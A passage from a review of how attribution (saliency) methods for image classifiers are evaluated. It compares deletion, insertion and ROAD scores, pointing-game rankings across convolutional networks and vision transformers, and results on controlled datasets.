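| Integrated Gradients | 0.500 | 0.059 | 0.292 | 81.7% |
| SmoothGrad | 0.387 | 0.101 | 0.447 | 89.5% |

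Coarse maps score well on insertion, and maps with scattered bright pixels score well on deletion. Blurring the SmoothGrad maps raised their insertion score from 0.387 to 0.565 and improved their ROAD score from 0.447 to 0.185 (lower is better), although blurring adds no information about the network.

Vandersmissen and Oramas conclude that insertion and deletion reward opposite things and that ROAD largely duplicates deletion. They base this on correlations across photographs, computed separately for each method. Those correlations partly reflect differences between the photographs, because if a network recognises an image easily, its class score will stay high under both deletion and ROAD, whatever the map looks like.

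When the eight methods are ranked by their average scores, the correlation between insertion and deletion is still negative (−0.62), but ROAD agrees closely with insertion (0.90) and not with deletion (−0.33). How the experimenter fills in the missing pixels can therefore matter more than whether the test removes pixels or adds them.

Gevaert and colleagues also found mostly low correlations between different measures. One of their measures comes close to a controlled test. They put an adversarial patch, a small image optimised to change the prediction, on each photograph and measured the overlap (IoU) between the patch and the highest-scoring pixels. Methods with coarse maps tended to do best on this measure, while methods with finer maps did better on deletion. This difference doesn't prove deletion wrong, because a few pixels of the patch may have been enough to change the prediction,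 and a map that marked only those pixels would get a low IoU.

### Convolutional networks and vision transformers

Researchers developed most of these methods for convolutional networks. A vision transformer instead divides the image into patches and combines information from all of them using a mechanism called attention. Nishankar and colleagues compared 13 attribution methods on one convolutional network, ResNet-50, and seven transformers or hybrids. The methods' rankings on the pointing game varied between networks, with an average correlation of 0.35, where 1 would mean identical rankings. The correlation was 0.17 between ResNet-50 and EfficientViT-B2, which uses linear attention, a form of attention that requires less computation.

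The table shows the share of attribution inside the object's exact outline on three of the networks.

| Method | ResNet-50 | ViT-B/16 | EfficientViT-B2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input gradient | 0.44 | 0.30 | 0.38 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.46 | 0.40 | 0.45 |
| VarGrad | 0.58 | 0.40 | 0.57 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.58 | 0.56 | 0.27 |

Grad-CAM's failure on EfficientViT is probably related to how that network spreads information. Nishankar and colleagues found that its final feature maps were much flatter than those of Swin, a transformer on which Grad-CAM did well. But the networks also differ in size, and they may rely on different parts of a photograph.

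In *What Pixels Are Enough?*, Trędowicz, Struski and colleagues (2026) report evidence for the last possibility. They searched for the smallest region that preserves a network's output. The regions often differed between a convolutional network and a transformer, even when both regions preserved the output about equally well. A lower overlap with the outline could therefore mean that the map is worse or that the network uses more of the background.

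Nishankar and colleagues also tested faithfulness correlation, which removes random sets of pixels and compares the total attribution of each set with the change in output. All averages were between −0.07 and 0.09, and the measure could not separate the methods. This may be because each set contained only 224 pixels, less than half a percent of the image, and because the researchers first took the absolute values of the scores, which gave pixels that count against the class the wrong sign. Kavak and Wachinger used signed scores and found differences between the methods, with averages of up to 0.21.

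Deletion and insertion remain standard in 2026, usually alongside other tests:

- *What Helps—and What Hurts* (2026) removes a transformer's 196 patches one at a time and subtracts the area for most-important-first from the area for least-important-first. On ImageNet, LRP scored 0.34 and attention rollout, which traces attention through the layers, scored 0.27. The paper's own method, BiCAM, scored 0.38.
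- *DAVE* (2026) combines pixel deletion with the grid pointing game and the share of attribution inside the object's box.
- *Learn to Rank* (2026) trains an attribution method to rank pixels by importance. Because such training could favour deletion and insertion, the paper adds ROAD and a comparison with object outlines.

Kavak and Wachinger's benchmark uses the widest range of measures of these tests. They tested nine to 15 methods on three datasets, with a ResNet-50 and a transformer. Integrated Gradients with a black baseline averaged 0.264 on deletion and 0.277 on insertion. Averaging over 16 baselines of random noise improved these scores to 0.090 and 0.458, and this version came first on seven of the nine measures. Part of the gain on deletion and insertion may come from the test itself, because it replaces pixels with the dataset's average colour, which is much closer to the average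 of the noise than to black.

### Comparison with the controlled datasets

The evidence against Guided Backpropagation applies best to ordinary photographs. Its maps barely changed between BAM's object and scene networks, and on ordinary photographs they barely change when the weights are random or the class is different. These tests don't require knowing the important pixels, because a map that stays the same for different networks cannot explain how they differ.

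The black baseline also causes errors in both settings. It hid dark watermarks in the experiment with the reversed colour scale, and it made Integrated Gradients fail in AttributionLab. Adversarial training helped in both DiffROAR and BlockMNIST, but the same researchers ran both tests, and DiffROAR measures the information in the pixels rather than the network's use of them.

Results for Grad-CAM are harder to compare because the tests require different levels of detail. Its coarse maps suit the pointing game, as they did BAM, but BackX required maps that pick out individual pixels. For ordinary photographs, nobody knows how detailed a map must be to reflect the network's decision.

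Researchers can check the deletion and insertion measures only where they know which pixels are important. In AttributionLab, the two measures worked well only when the replacement pixels had the background's colour, but a photograph has no single background colour.

Tests on ordinary photographs also have no counterpart to DiFull, where some pixels have no connection to the class score, because almost any pixel can slightly change a normal network's score. Suppressors are equally hard to identify, since nobody knows which background pixels a network uses to correct for lighting.
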